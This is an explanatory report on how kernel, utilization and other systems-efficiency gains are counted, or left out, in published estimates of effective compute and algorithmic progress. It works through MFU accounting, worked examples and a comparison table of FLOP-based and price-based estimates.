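# How kernel and systems efficiency is counted in estimates of effective compute and algorithmic progress

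## What do utilization, algorithmic progress and effective compute mean?

To train a large AI model, software passes text through the model, measures the error in each prediction, and adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, to reduce that error. Nearly all of this work consists of multiplications and additions on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Chip makers rate their products in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Researchers who track AI progress add up the FLOP in a model's final training run and call the total its training compute.

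A developer can improve its models by buying more compute, by finding a better learning algorithm that reaches the same ability with less arithmetic, or by improving the engineering so that the chips spend more of their time calculating rather than waiting. This last kind of gain is an increase in *systems efficiency*, the useful work done per chip-hour on fixed hardware with the learning algorithm unchanged. Faster low-level programs, better ways of spreading work over many chips, and less precise number formats all raise it.

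Most estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve count FLOP, so they miss the gains from reducing a chip's idle time, which lets it perform the same FLOP sooner.

### Kernels, and why chips wait

A GPU runs a model as a long series of *kernels*. *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts* (2026) describes a kernel as a small program that performs one operation across many threads at once. For example, one kernel multiplies two matrices, and the next applies a simple function to every entry of the result. Kernels run largely one after another, and each writes its output to the chip's main memory, where the next must fetch it.

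Fetching data from memory is slow. *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* (2022), by Horace He, who worked on the software framework PyTorch, gives the example of taking the cosine of each number in a list, then the cosine of each result. Two separate kernels access memory four times (read, write, read, write). A single kernel that takes both cosines accesses it only twice, and finishes about twice as fast because memory access takes up nearly all the time. Engineers call this fusion, and it doesn't change the number of cosines computed. FlashAttention is a well-known fused kernel for attention, the step in which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. It merges two matrix multiplications and the operation between them, so the intermediate results don't have to be written to memory and read back.

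He also measured how much arithmetic a chip can do while it waits for data. His program repeatedly doubled every number in a list inside one fused kernel. The running time barely increased until the kernel was doing 64 multiplications per number. With few multiplications, the GPU reached 0.2 trillion FLOP/s, against a ceiling of 9.75 trillion for that kind of operation.

Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues at Google DeepMind turn this into a simple calculation in How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* (2025). Any operation has two minimum times:

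- arithmetic time = FLOP ÷ the chip's peak FLOP/s
- communication time = bytes to move ÷ bytes per second the connection can carry

If the software overlaps an operation's arithmetic and data movement perfectly, the operation takes as long as the slower of the two. If it cannot overlap them at all, the operation takes the sum of their times. NVIDIA's H100 chip can perform 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second in the 16-bit format BF16 and move 3.35 trillion bytes a second to and from its memory, so an operation must perform roughly 300 FLOP for each byte it moves to use the chip's full arithmetic capacity. Large matrix multiplications reach this ratio once each copy of the model handles about 300 tokens (word fragments) at a time, but many of the smaller operations between them never reach it.

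The same calculation applies to traffic between chips, where the connections are much slower. One Google chip in the chapter's examples reads 820 billion bytes a second from its own memory, while the link to its neighbour carries 45 billion in each direction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the communication overhead at 10 to 15% for one common way of dividing a model over 64 GPUs. Developers who also split the model into four successive stages lose 15 to 25% of the time, because later stages sit idle at the start and earlier stages sit idle at the end. On a 512-GPU cluster, assigning machines to a job at random can make it two or three times slower because the network becomes congested.

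Utilization also falls when GPUs sit idle, which can happen because the program that issues instructions falls behind or because a machine fails and the run has to restart. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% of the chips' peak in steady pretraining but 18% averaged over all steps, and attributes the difference to warming up again after restarts.

### Model FLOP utilization

Percentages like these are *model FLOP utilization*, or MFU, the usual measure of how well a training run uses its chips:

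MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

A common rule puts training FLOP per token at six times the number of parameters. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Attention adds a further term that grows with the length of the text. By the six-times rule, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 4.2e11 FLOP per token. If a thousand H100s train it at 942,000 tokens a second, they do 3.96e17 FLOP/s of useful work against a combined peak of 9.89e17, so the MFU is 40%. *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, gives 30 to 50% as typical for large distributed runs.

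The numerator counts only the FLOP that the model's mathematics requires, not any extra FLOP the chips perform. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) shows why this matters. Training has to keep intermediate results for the backward pass, and large models produce more of them than memory can hold. A standard remedy is to discard them and recompute them later, which can add 30 to 40% to the running time. The paper introduces ways to avoid most of that recomputation. On a 175-billion-parameter model, the size of GPT-3, they cut the time per training step from 18.13 to 13.75 seconds and gave an MFU of 51.4%. Those times imply an MFU of about 39% under the old method.

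Counting every operation the chips performed would have shown almost no change. Full recomputation adds a second forward pass, about a third more FLOP, so by that count the old method ran the chips at roughly 52% of peak, compared with 52.8% for the new one. The count hides the improvement because it includes the unnecessary operations. The "GPU utilization" figure that monitoring tools display is even cruder, since it mostly records whether any kernel is running. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that this figure can stay high while MFU drops, because a chip waiting on memory still has a kernel running.

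Reported MFU depends on how both the numerator and the denominator are counted. The denominator should be the peak for the number format in use, but NVIDIA's specification sheet lists a BF16 figure for the H100 that is twice the peak for ordinary matrices, because it assumes that half the entries are zero in a set pattern. Using that figure turns an MFU of 40% into 20%. The numerator depends on how attention is counted. In a language model each token attends only to earlier tokens, so only half of the possible pairs need calculating. MaxText's *Performance metrics*, a documentation page for a Google training library, records that the library used to count all of them. This makes little difference with texts of 8,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens, where attention may be around 90% of the total computation, it nearly doubles the reported MFU with no change in speed. Comparisons between developers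 are therefore somewhat suspect. It is much safer to compare one codebase before and after a change, with the counting rule fixed.

Nor is 100% within reach. According to Austin and colleagues, H100s usually manage only 80 to 85% of their claimed peak.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Improvements in algorithms are measured differently. In 2020, OpenAI proposed tracking how much compute it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the FLOP needed to reach that level, and *algorithmic progress* is the rise in that efficiency over time. OpenAI's test case was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, a newer design, EfficientNet, could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less training compute. Algorithmic efficiency on this task had therefore risen 44-fold, doubling about every 16 months.

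*Effective compute* adjusts for this, much as economists adjust for prices:

effective compute = training FLOP × algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year

If a new technique halves the FLOP needed for some level of performance, a run of 1e24 FLOP that uses it counts as 2e24 in base-year terms. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the paper behind OpenAI's AlexNet figures, was an early use of this idea. It estimated that effective compute for the largest experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, the product of 300,000-fold growth in FLOP and a 25-fold gain in efficiency. For image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) later estimated that algorithms alone double effective compute about every nine months, with a 95% interval from under four months to more than two years.

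*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on the use of compute limits in regulation, stresses that effective compute depends on the chosen measure of performance, which makes it harder to pin down than raw FLOP. The efficiency gain from a better algorithm can also depend on the size of the training run. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older architecture at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16. A single number for algorithmic efficiency is therefore an approximation around a particular scale. Such a number also tends to include improvements in training data, which is why Epoch's author prefers the term "software progress". Across the estimates he collected for language models, the error bars run from about 1.1 times to 300 times a year. That range is too wide for a 25% gain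 in utilization to be detectable from the trend alone, so readers have to check the definitions to know whether an estimate includes it.

### One identity, two ways to split it

Training FLOP is itself a product. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, describing how to estimate it from hardware records, multiply training time by the number of processors, their peak FLOP/s and the utilization rate. Put that into the definition of effective compute and five factors appear:

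effective compute = chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilization × algorithmic efficiency

This holds by definition as long as every factor refers to the same run and number format. Any disagreement is over where to draw the line between what the developer had and how well the developer used it, and there are two natural places to draw it.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Training compute is the number of chips × training time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization, so a gain in utilization counts as more training compute, not as algorithmic progress.

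**The hardware split** groups the terms as (chips × time × peak FLOP/s) × (utilization × algorithmic efficiency). The first factor now measures hardware, in chip-hours weighted by each chip's peak speed. Utilization moves to the second factor, with algorithmic efficiency.

Both splits are correct, but they suit different purposes. The FLOP split is useful for studying how performance grows with the amount of training, because a model trained with 1e24 FLOP learns the same whether training took a month or a year. The hardware split is useful for a developer with a fixed stock of chips or a fixed budget. OpenAI made a similar distinction in 2020 when it called dollar cost a less narrowly algorithmic measure than FLOP, partly because utilization affects cost.

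Published data mostly follow the FLOP split. Epoch AI divided the growth of training compute into faster chips, more chips and longer runs. It considered utilization as a fourth source but left it out because only 22 models had usable figures and the trend among them was slight. Epoch's database estimates a model's FLOP in two ways. The preferred method counts operations from the model's size and the amount of data, without using utilization. The other multiplies chip-time by the chip's peak speed and a utilization rate, which is assumed if the developer didn't report one. For ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model, 2,500 chip-days at a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 30% give 8.1e21 FLOP.

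That assumption can slightly distort estimates of algorithmic progress. If the true rate were 40%, the run would have used a third more FLOP than recorded, and anyone comparing the model's performance with its recorded compute would credit the effect of the extra compute to a better algorithm.

### A worked example

A thousand chips with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s each, running for 30 days (2.59 million seconds) at 40% utilization, perform about 1.03e24 FLOP. If better kernels raise utilization to 50% and nothing else changes, the same job takes 24 days. If the developer instead uses the chips for the full 30 days, they perform about 1.28e24 FLOP, enough to train the 70-billion-parameter model above on about 3.1 trillion tokens instead of 2.4 trillion.

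For comparison, the last column of the table shows a case where utilization stays at 40% and a better learning algorithm cuts the FLOP needed by a fifth.

| | Starting point | 50% utilization, same job | 50% utilization, same 30 days | Better algorithm, same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 30 | 24 | 30 | 24 |
| Chip-hours | 720,000 | 576,000 | 720,000 | 576,000 |
| Training FLOP | 1.03e24 | 1.03e24 | 1.28e24 | 0.82e24 |
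| Algorithmic efficiency in FLOP (start = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Utilization × algorithmic efficiency (start = 1) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Effective compute (starting-point FLOP) | 1.03e24 | 1.03e24 | 1.28e24 | 1.03e24 |

In both 24-day columns, the developer gets an equally good model six days early and uses a fifth less chip time. Under the FLOP split, the better algorithm counts as 25% algorithmic progress, while the better kernels leave both compute and algorithmic efficiency unchanged. The kernel gain appears only if the developer spends the saved time on a bigger run, and then it counts as more compute. If the developer spends the six days on experiments for the next model, the record of this training run does not show the gain. The hardware split counts a 25% gain in all three cases.

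So far people have done most of this engineering by hand, which takes a long time and requires expert knowledge of each chip. That is part of the reason many researchers have tried to automate it with language models, and *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026) surveys their attempts. This work matters to a larger argument about feedback, in which AI systems do research that produces better or more numerous AI systems, which then do more research. On a fixed stock of chips, whether that loop speeds up or dies out depends heavily on how much each round of research effort improves efficiency.

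Suppose an AI system wrote the kernels that raised the thousand chips' utilization from 40% to 50%. Do existing measurements count the gain as better algorithms, better hardware or more compute, or do they leave it out? And should a model of AI speeding up AI research treat the gain as more compute for experiments and for running AI researchers, or as more compute for training the next model?

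## Do published estimates of algorithmic progress include kernel and utilization gains?

Most published estimates don't include kernel and utilization gains, because nearly all of them count training FLOP. Estimates based on prices do include kernel gains, and so does a guess by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, judging by its wording. Some FLOP-based estimates also include utilization gains by accident.

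The headline figures are similar despite these differences. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post about large language models (LLMs), compares three of them: a finding by researchers at Epoch that the compute needed halves about every 8 months, Amodei's guess of 4x a year, and an estimate of 3x a year from a study of prices. These give halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The three figures describe different things, so their closeness is not independent confirmation of one result. A better kernel could change only the last two.

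One way to tell whether an estimate includes kernel and utilization gains is to check whether any of its inputs would change if the same training run finished sooner.

### Estimates that count operations

OpenAI's 2020 study *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* is the clearest example of why a FLOP count misses kernel gains. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown calculated the FLOP for each design by multiplying three numbers, none of which depends on kernel speed: the operations per image, the number of images in ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled photographs), and the number of passes through ImageNet that the design needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image, while EfficientNet took 4 passes at 0.39 billion. The 44-fold gain comes from making about 22 times fewer passes, with about half as many operations in each.

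None of the three numbers involves time, so the estimate would still have been 44 if every kernel had run twice as fast. Hernandez and Brown list better kernels, higher utilization and lower-precision arithmetic among the gains they left out and among the reasons 44 might be too low. They chose to count FLOP because arithmetic speed, rather than memory or communication, had usually limited their own research runs.

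A FLOP count can also overstate progress. A design that needs half the operations but runs at half the utilization saves no time, yet it counts as a doubling of algorithmic efficiency.

Four years later the same question reached language models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, using how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and from an older collection called Penn Treebank. They began with a scaling law, a formula that links a model's prediction error to its size and its training data:

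L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error (the loss), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. The paper then replaces N and D with "effective" values that each grow by a fixed percentage a year, so a billion parameters in 2023 are equivalent to a larger number in 2014. Training FLOP is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. The estimated doubling time for effective compute is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

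The method uses each model's prediction error, publication date, parameter count and dataset size. It doesn't use chip-hours or utilization, or need a separate FLOP estimate. Two otherwise identical models, one trained with FlashAttention and one without, have the same parameter count and dataset size and essentially the same error, so no kernel can directly change the 8.4-month estimate. However, the paper's introduction lists FlashAttention and software frameworks among the algorithmic improvements behind recent progress.

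If the developer uses the time saved to train on more tokens, D goes up and the method counts the improvement as scale. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that, from 2014 to 2023, algorithms increased effective compute by a factor of 22,000 and physical compute increased it by a factor of about a million. The physical compute factor includes any increase in the size of training runs from better kernels, along with the increases from more chips, faster chips and longer runs.

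Kernel and utilization gains can affect the 22,000 in one indirect way. Better use of memory can make a design practical that would otherwise run too slowly, and that design may predict text better for the same N and D. Long contexts are an example. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the original transformer could in principle read a text of any length, but that beyond a fairly short length its memory demands would drive utilization towards zero. Later forms of attention removed much of that memory demand, and a model that sees more of the preceding text usually predicts the next word better. This effect probably mattered little up to 2023, since Ho and colleagues looked at context length separately and found their main result broadly unchanged.

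A bigger problem with the 8-month figure is that it assumes all developers had equally good algorithms and data at any given time. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

### Scale dependence

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions that account for the factor of 22,000. They trained small models with and without various improvements and compared the FLOP each model needed to reach the same error on text it had not seen. Most single changes saved less than half the compute. The changes also overlapped, so together they gave a 7.9-fold gain rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

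Much more of the progress came from improvements whose value grows with the size of the run. In these experiments, a modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target than an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. For a harder target, it needed 29 times less. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The switch to transformers contributes 352-fold, and a correction to the balance between parameters and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributes another 3.7-fold. Measured in logarithms, these two make up 88% of the total. This breakdown relies on a long extrapolation, because the experiments were tiny compared with real training runs.

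All of these comparisons are in FLOP at a fixed error, so a faster kernel has no effect on them. They also leave out the transformer's better use of hardware. An LSTM has to finish with one token before it can start on the next, which leaves much of a GPU idle, while a transformer processes all the tokens of a training text at once. The gap between the two would probably be wider in days on the same chips than it is in FLOP. Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's advantage at about 7-fold, but they acknowledge that this may be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use large amounts of compute.

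Kernel gains can also enter measured algorithmic progress by a second indirect route, because some algorithms' efficiency advantages depend on scale. In an experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. At that rate, a developer who used a 25% utilization gain to do a 25% larger training run would increase the advantage by very roughly another 10%, without any new algorithm. The increase appears only when the LSTM is the baseline. Early and modern transformers improve with compute at nearly the same rate, so a comparison with an early transformer would show no extra efficiency from the larger run.

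*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* goes further and treats the 8-month halving time as mostly an artefact of this kind. If the field had switched to transformers in 2018 and then only trained larger ones, the method would still have shown algorithmic progress every year.

### How utilization leaks into a FLOP count

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, a 2022 study of image classifiers by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, seems to contradict all this. They found that compute requirements halve every nine months, compared with 16 months in OpenAI's estimate. They said the results differ because OpenAI had picked an easy target and because their own method captures software gains that OpenAI's might miss, such as improvements in cuBLAS and cuDNN (NVIDIA's libraries of ready-made kernels), Triton (a language and compiler for writing kernels) and DeepSpeed (a library for large training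 runs).

The second reason is doubtful. Erdil and Besiroglu modeled the accuracy of 124 image classifiers as a function of training FLOP, the number of training images and the year. They counted the improvement associated with the year, after controlling for FLOP and images, as algorithmic progress. A better version of cuDNN makes each operation faster but doesn't change the number of operations, so it can't show up as algorithmic progress for models whose FLOP they calculated from the architecture, dataset size and number of passes.

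It can for models whose FLOP they inferred from chip-time, as Epoch's database also does, often with an assumed utilization of 0.3. If the real rate differs, the recorded FLOP is wrong:

recorded FLOP = true FLOP × (assumed utilization ÷ actual utilization)

Now compare an earlier and a later model with the same performance, and use the same assumed rate for both. The assumed rate cancels out, which leaves:

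measured gain = true gain × (later actual utilization ÷ earlier actual utilization)

In the earlier worked example, better kernels raised utilization from 40% to 50% and shortened a run of 1.03e24 FLOP from 30 days to 24. A researcher who assumes 40% utilization for both runs will estimate 1.03e24 FLOP for the first and 0.82e24 for the second, and will conclude that algorithms improved 1.25-fold. The researcher would get the same estimates if the developer had instead found a better algorithm and left the kernels unchanged. Assuming 30% for both runs lowers the estimates to 0.77e24 and 0.62e24, but the ratio is still 1.25.

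A wrong assumption about utilization doesn't distort the trend if it is off by the same factor every year. A change in utilization that the assumption misses does distort it, and can make algorithmic progress look faster or slower. If utilization falls from 50% to 40% because a developer moved to a larger cluster that is harder to use efficiently, an estimate that still assumes 50% understates algorithmic efficiency by a fifth. A change of number format can also distort the estimate. A run that uses a faster format performs more operations per second, and if the researcher multiplies by the old format's peak, the uncounted operations look like a better algorithm.

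Over long periods, utilization gains can make up only a fairly small share of measured algorithmic progress, because utilization cannot exceed 100%. If typical utilization rose from 10% to 50% over ten years, which is a generous assumption, and every FLOP figure came from chip-hours, the gains would contribute a factor of 5. Halving compute requirements every nine months for ten years gives a factor of about 10,000, so utilization would account for about a sixth of the trend on a logarithmic scale. The real share in the vision study is probably much lower, since many of its figures came from counting operations.

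### Estimates based on capability scores

The more recent estimates measure models by a broad capability score instead of their error on an old text collection. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests, since single tests are a poor basis for long trends because models soon get nearly everything right. It fits one capability number for each model and one difficulty number for each test, so that a model scores 50% on a test when the two numbers are equal.

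To get from capability to algorithmic progress they used a simple relation:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. The estimates of k come from comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA, and they average 0.168. Models of one generation share a training recipe, so any difference between them should come from compute. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. By this estimate, the FLOP needed for a given capability falls about sixfold every year (e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6).

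The estimate is very uncertain, mostly because of k. The LLaMA 2 models imply a fourfold annual gain, and the LLaMA 3.1 models imply a twentyfold one. With statistical error included, the annual gain ranges from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50.

A faster kernel doesn't change either side of that equation. Ho and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that the capability score leaves out speed and price, and the compute term is training FLOP. Errors in the recorded FLOP do affect the estimate, so an unrecorded rise in utilization from 40% to 50% would still appear as a 1.25-fold gain, though this is small compared with a range of 1 to 50.

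Utilization may matter more in estimates for recent models than for older ones. The 2024 language-model study needed only parameter counts and dataset sizes, and it used models for which both had been published. Many of today's leading developers publish neither, and Epoch AI says that models' training compute is often unknown. An analyst who knows only which chips were used and how long the run lasted has to assume a utilization rate to estimate the compute.

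In the same month, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published an estimate of what he calls catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. He picks a narrow band of capability, finds the models that reach it with less and less compute, and measures the slope. According to Epoch AI's summary, his median is 16x a year and his overall guess is 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. Like the Rosetta Stone estimate, this is a rate in training FLOP, so it excludes kernel gains by definition.

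This method is more sensitive to errors in the FLOP figures, because it may rely on a few models released close together. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over a year, that would be a 5^12-fold improvement. By the same arithmetic, an unnoticed rise in utilization from 40% to 50% between two models a month apart would appear as an annual rate of almost 15x. Taking the median of many slopes removes most such outliers, but it can't remove a drift in utilization shared across models.

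Efficiency gains can also enter estimates based on capability scores indirectly, by lowering the cost of running models rather than training them. Ho and colleagues warn that test scores often depend heavily on how much compute a model uses while answering. In their data, all the models that advanced the frontier after October 2024 were reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. If an engineer halves the cost of generating a token, the developer can generate twice as much working for the same money. If the test score rises as a result, an estimate measured in training FLOP will attribute the improvement to algorithms.

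Synthetic training data raises the same issue. When a large model writes the training text for a smaller one, analysts typically count only the smaller model's training FLOP, as Epoch AI explains. Faster kernels let the large model produce that text in less hardware time, and more or better text can reduce the FLOP that the smaller model needs. The gain then looks algorithmic, although part of it came from uncounted compute. The main Rosetta Stone estimate excludes models known to have learned from larger ones in this way, but developers don't always disclose the practice. Neither estimate isolates this effect, so its size is unknown.

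Epoch AI's 2026 overview gives its author's best guess for algorithmic progress as about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. This estimate covers all training compute, including the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions, but it is still a rate per FLOP.

### Estimates based on price

Training costs reflect kernel and utilization gains, because developers pay for chips by the hour whether the chips are calculating or idle. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown found that the FLOP needed to match ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, had fallen tenfold in four years. They also noted that entrants in DawnBench, a public contest, had cut the cost of training to the same accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year.

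The figures of 184 and 10 come from comparisons over different periods and with different models, so their ratio of about 18 does not measure a systems gain. Newer chips and cheaper cloud services also lowered the cost. The contest shows only that a measure in dollars can change much faster than a measure in FLOP, and utilization is one of several causes.

*The Price of Progress*, a separate 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, measures the price of running a model at a given level of quality, not the cost of training it. It removes some of the other causes of falling prices. As quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the researchers looked only at open models, to control for the effects of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about 3x a year, which they call algorithmic efficiency.

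A faster kernel does change this number. Suppose a company rents a chip for $2 an hour and serves a million tokens an hour with it. Better kernels raise this to 1.25 million, so the cost per million tokens drops from $2 to $1.60. The model's quality and the chip's rental price haven't changed, so dividing out hardware prices leaves the whole 1.25-fold gain in the estimate, provided the company passes the saving on to customers. The same goes for other methods that make models cheaper to serve, such as storing their parameters in fewer bits or letting a small model draft text for a large one to check.

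It is unclear how much of the 3x comes from such work. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of it to distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. As large models improve, so do the small models distilled from them, which can then reach a quality that used to require a bigger, more expensive model. That seems plausible, but the price data alone can't confirm it. The figure also doesn't cover training, where a developer may use different kernels and face different bottlenecks.

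For training, the post offers a rough cost comparison of its own. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 on chip time to train GPT-2. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, later released nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train. This is a 600-fold fall in seven years, which the post splits as follows:

- 6x from cheaper hardware
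- 5x from better learning algorithms
- 2.5x from optimizing the software for the hardware
- 8x from better data

The post describes this split as a guess. If it's right, systems work improved cost-efficiency by about 14% a year, much less than the total improvement of 150% a year. A FLOP-based estimate would have included the 5x and 8x gains but excluded the 2.5x gain from systems work.

### What Amodei's 4x a year refers to

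Only one of the widely cited figures explicitly includes systems work in its definition. In a 2025 essay, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Amodei introduces the "compute multiplier". With a twofold multiplier, a developer gets 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. A multiplier can come from a change to the model's architecture or, he writes, from "simply a way of running the model more efficiently on the underlying hardware". So a kernel that cuts the cost of a training run by a fifth is a compute multiplier of 1.25.

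He then gives two rates. The first, from a paper his team published in 2020, is 1.68x a year, which matches the AlexNet study's doubling every 16 months. He thinks progress has probably sped up since then, and adds that the old figure "also doesn't take efficiency and hardware into account", which Hernandez and Brown's own list of omissions confirms. He guesses that the rate today is "maybe ~4x/year".

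The 4x probably includes systems efficiency, because he has just defined multipliers to include it and criticised the older figure for leaving it out. It is less clear whether the 4x also includes better chips. He says new generations of hardware have the same effect, and he criticises the older figure for omitting them too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an Epoch estimate that FLOP per dollar improves by about 30% a year. If the 4x includes hardware gains, dividing them out leaves about 3.1x for algorithms and systems work combined. If it doesn't, algorithms and systems work account for the full 4x.

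Either way, the systems share is unknown. Dividing Amodei's 4 by 1.68 gives 2.4, but this isn't the contribution of kernels, because he also believes algorithms themselves now improve faster than they did in 2020. He offers no data or breakdown, though as the head of an AI company he may well have seen evidence he can't publish.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* casts doubt on Amodei's figure of 4x a year. That rate would give a factor of 16,000 over seven years, and the post argues that Amodei must have at least 3,000 in mind even if progress was slower in earlier years. The known changes to the transformer in that time come nowhere near this, and systems gains can't fill the gap because utilization can't exceed 100%. The post's author, who admits to having no experience of training such models, suspects that some of the multipliers are double counted because the same gains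 also appear in Anthropic's growth in compute. Still, the argument about the utilization ceiling is good, and it applies to any claim that kernel and utilization gains can sustain fast exponential progress for many years on the same hardware.

Anthropic has published one other rate, 3x a year for improvements made after a model's initial training. Epoch AI describes it as an informal estimate given without supporting reasoning, so readers cannot tell whether it includes systems gains.

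The table converts the rates to annual gains where possible. "Leak" means that an estimate can mistakenly include a change in utilization where researchers inferred FLOP from chip-hours.

| Estimate | Unit | Rate | Are kernel and utilization gains included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | FLOP to match AlexNet | 44x in seven years, or 1.7x a year | No |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | FLOP for a given accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5x a year | No, but with a leak |
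| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Parameters × tokens for a given prediction error | 2.7x a year | No |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | FLOP for a given prediction error | 3,360x over the LSTM at 2023 compute levels; the annual rate depends on scale and yardstick | No |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | FLOP for a given capability score | 6x a year (range 1x to 50x) | No, but with a possible leak |
| Scher (MIRI), 2025 | FLOP to match an existing capability | 16x a year (median); overall guess 20x | No, but with a possible leak |
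| *The Price of Progress*, 2025 | Price of running a model of given quality, after hardware prices | 3x a year | Yes, for serving only |
| Amodei, 2025 | Dollars for a given performance | 4x a year (a guess) | Yes, by its wording; share unknown |

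## When are systems gains recorded as hardware progress or compute growth?

Systems work is recorded as compute growth when it keeps utilization steady while a developer adds chips. It is recorded as hardware progress when it lets a developer use a chip's faster number formats. An analyst who then adds these gains to the total as a separate item counts them twice, because the total already includes them. Some systems work also makes longer texts or larger models feasible, and a speed-up measured on a fixed task misses most of that benefit.

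### Larger clusters

Adding chips to a training job usually lowers utilization, because the chips spend more of their time exchanging data. Engineers then work to restore it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that an outsider sees only that utilization is the same as last year and the models are bigger, and concludes that algorithmic progress was zero and compute growth was high.

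The post gives an example. Suppose Anthropic trains at 60% utilization and then buys more chips. The larger network creates new bottlenecks, and utilization drops to 40% until engineers rewrite the low-level software and restore it to 60%. The post doesn't say how many chips Anthropic buys, so assume the number doubles. If the old cluster's useful compute is 1, then:

- the doubled cluster at 40% provides 2 × (40 ÷ 60) = 1.33
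- the doubled cluster at 60% provides 2

The repair raises useful compute from 1.33 to 2, a gain of 1.5x, but the doubling in training FLOP already includes that gain. An analyst who reads 2x compute growth from the training records and multiplies it by 1.5 for better software gets 3x, when the developer has only 2x. After five such rounds, the analyst would report 243x instead of 32x. The post suggests that Amodei's 4x a year may include this kind of double counting.

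The numbers in the example are realistic. In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on clusters of different sizes, giving each GPU the same amount of work. They used a common method that spreads the model's parameters over all the GPUs and gathers them when needed. Going from 128 to 2,048 H100s cut throughput per GPU by 37%. Power use per GPU fell by only 6%, so the GPUs used almost as much power while waiting as while working.

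They then also split each layer's matrices between small groups of GPUs, a technique called tensor parallelism. At 2,048 GPUs this raised throughput by 52.6%. If they measured that gain from the same starting point, which seems likely, each GPU was back to about 96% of its speed in the 128-GPU cluster. With 16 times as many GPUs, total throughput was about 10 times as high before they added tensor parallelism and about 15 times as high afterward.

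The repair used tensor parallelism, which was already several years old. The usual advice was to avoid it if the model fitted in memory without it, but Fernandez and colleagues found that this advice is wrong for large clusters that share out parameters in this way. A gain of 1.5x can therefore come from choosing better settings, which is one reason to hesitate before calling it algorithmic progress.

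Engineers cannot always recover the whole loss. Fernandez and colleagues kept the total batch at 32 examples and spread it over more GPUs. MFU fell from 40% on 16 GPUs to under 15% on 256, even with the best way they found to split the work at each GPU count, because each GPU had too little arithmetic to do while it waited for data.

Faster chips cause the same problem as more chips. On one workload, with the best split for each chip, MFU was about 60% on NVIDIA's A100 and 41% on the newer H100. The H100's peak arithmetic speed is 3.2 times the A100's, but its connections to memory and to other chips improved by only 50 to 70%, so the real speed-up was about 2.2x. If engineers then raised the H100's MFU to 60% with better kernels, the speed-up would reach 3.2x, and most people would credit the chip for the gain.

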